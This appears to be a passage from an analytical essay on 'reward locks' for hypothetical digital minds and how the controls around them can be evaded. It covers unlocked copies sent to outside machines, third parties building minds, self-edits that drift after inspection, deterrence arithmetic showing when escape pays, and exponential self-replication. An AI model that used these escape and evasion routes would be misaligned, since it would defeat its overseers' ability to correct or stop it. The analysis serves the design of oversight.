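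The mind breaks the premise about creation if it sends out a copy, and the premise that no mind loses its lock if it moves to the other machine itself.

A willing third party is a slightly different problem. Suppose the waterworks mind only describes a design, and a company abroad builds and runs it. The company is arguably the creator, so locked minds may still create only locked minds. But the guarantee also depended on nobody else creating minds. The company might want a capable worker without paying for inspections. Others might help on principle. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and some people may see a lock as such a failure.

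Governments could narrow the gap by requiring every large computing provider to check the registry before it starts a mind, and by making anyone who runs an unlicensed mind liable for the harm it does. Coverage would have to be extremely high. By Shiller's estimate for 2035, a rule covering 99.99% of the world's AI computation would still leave enough for 532 million digital minds, or far fewer if each needed much more computation than he assumes. The host can help by limiting how much information leaves through its channels, but a message of a few sentences could be enough to ask a third party for help.

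The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that success rates on its controlled tests of self-replication skills rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's main benchmark tests the steps of replication separately, and AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed every step could carry out the whole process.

More recent experiments by Anthropic covered the whole process. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the stronger models completed it in simplified tests, with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that such models would be hard to shut down because there would be no central off switch. These results make outside machines a more serious gap in the controls, but they don't show that a mind would use one to escape a reward lock. None of the tests involved a lock, and a model can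 copy itself without changing what it is rewarded for.

### A mind that changes after its inspection

A licensed mind can change after passing every check. The waterworks mind learns from each season and may edit its planner at any time, so the version running in December may have little in common with the one inspectors approved in January. If the new planner ignores the locked score, the score is still locked but no longer guides the mind's choices. This breaks the premise that no mind loses its lock, if "lock" includes the connection between the score and those choices. Supervised creation misses the change because no new process starts, and the licence and registry entry still describe the old version.

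The change may be unintentional. A planner that learned to predict its score from the weather might gradually rely on the prediction and stop reading the score. Inspectors can check the planner again, but by Rice's theorem no test can always reveal what a new version will do.

A limit on edits helps only if the host compares each version of the mind's program with the last one that inspectors approved. Suppose the host instead compares each version with the previous day's, and lets the mind replace 1% of its program each day, chosen without regard to what it has already replaced. After a year, less than 3% of the inspected program would remain (0.99³⁶⁵), even though the mind never exceeded the daily limit. With a limit of 10% since the last inspection, a mind that changed 1% a day would need another inspection after about ten days.

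Good records would let inspectors focus on what had changed. In L3M, a log of each agent's turns keeps everything in order, and only the harness can write to it. When an agent returns to an earlier point, the harness notes this in the log and erases nothing. A similar record of a mind's edits could show when its planner stopped using the score and which other minds it had created since then. Nested minds could still be hard to find, because inspectors can't tell from a log of edits alone what the edited program computes.

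L3M also limits how far a change can spread. An agent can edit its own copy of its persona (the files that hold its instructions), but only a person can publish those edits to the shared version that new agents start from. A host could treat approved designs for minds the same way. If a leak searcher's planner drifted, the fault would stay in that searcher and any copies made from it, while new searchers would start from the approved design.

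### When the threat of detection works

If the host can't close every gap, it may still be able to make using one a bad bet. Let G be what the maker gains from evasion, p the chance of detection, and L what the maker loses if somebody detects it. Evasion is unattractive when

pL > G

In the earlier example of reviewing new children, G was 4 and L was 10, so a chance of review above 0.4 was enough to remove the temptation.

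This works because the mind that gains is also the one that loses. Suppose instead that the waterworks mind gets an unlocked copy onto an outside machine. As before, the copy's future is worth 10, the maker's own is worth 6, and w is the weight that the maker gives to the copy's reward. If somebody detects the evasion, the host pauses the maker for good, but the copy keeps running. Leaving aside the cost of making the copy, evasion then pays whenever

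10w > 6p

A maker that regards the copy as itself has a w of 1. It would go ahead even if detection were certain, because it would give up 6 and get 10. The host can't solve this with a harsher penalty, because scores in this example can't fall below 0 and the maker has only 6 to lose. If the maker installs a successor and switches itself off, it has already given up its own future, so the host has nothing to threaten it with.

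Designers could give the maker more to lose by setting the scoring scale so that honest work usually earned 0.9 a day instead of 0.6. The maker's future would then be worth 9. If detection were certain, it would deter any maker with a w below 0.9, up from 0.6. But a good day and an excellent day would receive almost the same score, so the mind would learn less from the difference.

The threat also becomes stronger if the authority can stop the copy as well as the maker, but only if it acts quickly. Suppose detection is certain and comes after t days. By then, the copy has received reward worth 10(1 − 0.9ᵗ), and the maker loses only what remained of its own future, worth 6 × 0.9ᵗ. For a maker that regards the copy as itself, the amounts are:

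| Days until detection | Gain from the copy | Loss to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

Evasion becomes worth the risk between the fourth and fifth days. The random inspections described earlier took a little over seven days on average to find a failed lock, so they wouldn't deter this maker even if finding the copy always meant stopping it.

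The model also assumes that the mind weighs the penalty against the chance of being caught. It applies poorly to an ignorant mind that leaves out a lock by accident, or to one that wrongly believes it will never be caught. In those cases, inspection matters because it finds the mistake, whatever the penalty.

### Finding the first copy before it multiplies

Everything so far concerns a single copy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply exponentially until some other constraint stopped them, and go through population changes in a fraction of a human lifetime that would take people centuries. If the number of copies doubles every d days and detection takes t days, one copy becomes

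2^(t/d)

copies by the time anybody notices, up to the limit of the available computation.

| Time until detection | Doubling every week | Doubling every day | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 2 | 17 million |
| One week | 2 | 128 | As many as the computation allows |
| 30 days | 20 | 1.1 billion | As many as the computation allows |

Because the copies multiply exponentially, small improvements in detection speed greatly reduce their number. If the copies double daily, finding them after three and a half days instead of seven leaves about 11 instead of 128. Their number stops growing once they fill the available computation, so faster detection reduces it only if they are found before then.

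On the host's own machines, the quota sets that limit. In the earlier example, only four small minds fit beside the waterworks mind, so there is no room for more after two doublings. Outside machines have no such limit, and detection is likely to take longest there. Growth there may be slow, at least at first. Anthropic expects self-replicating AI systems to spread slowly and to rely on poorly protected computers, according to The Straits Times.

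Making many copies weakens deterrence. A maker that expected 128 copies to survive, each with a future worth 10, would gain even if it cared about each one less than a hundredth as much as it cared about itself. Many copies are also harder to remove. A search has to find every copy, because a single survivor could rebuild the whole population in a week. If the search has a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it finds both of two copies about 98% of the time, but all 128 only about 28% of the time.

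Larger populations are easier to notice, which helps the authority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being detected each day, a lone copy will go undetected for 100 days on average, while a population that doubles daily will probably be detected within a week. A cautious mind might therefore stop at one copy. It could still increase its reward by running that copy faster, since Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times as fast as people if they had enough hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, one unlocked mind would get about 19 years of reward in the week before an inspector came.
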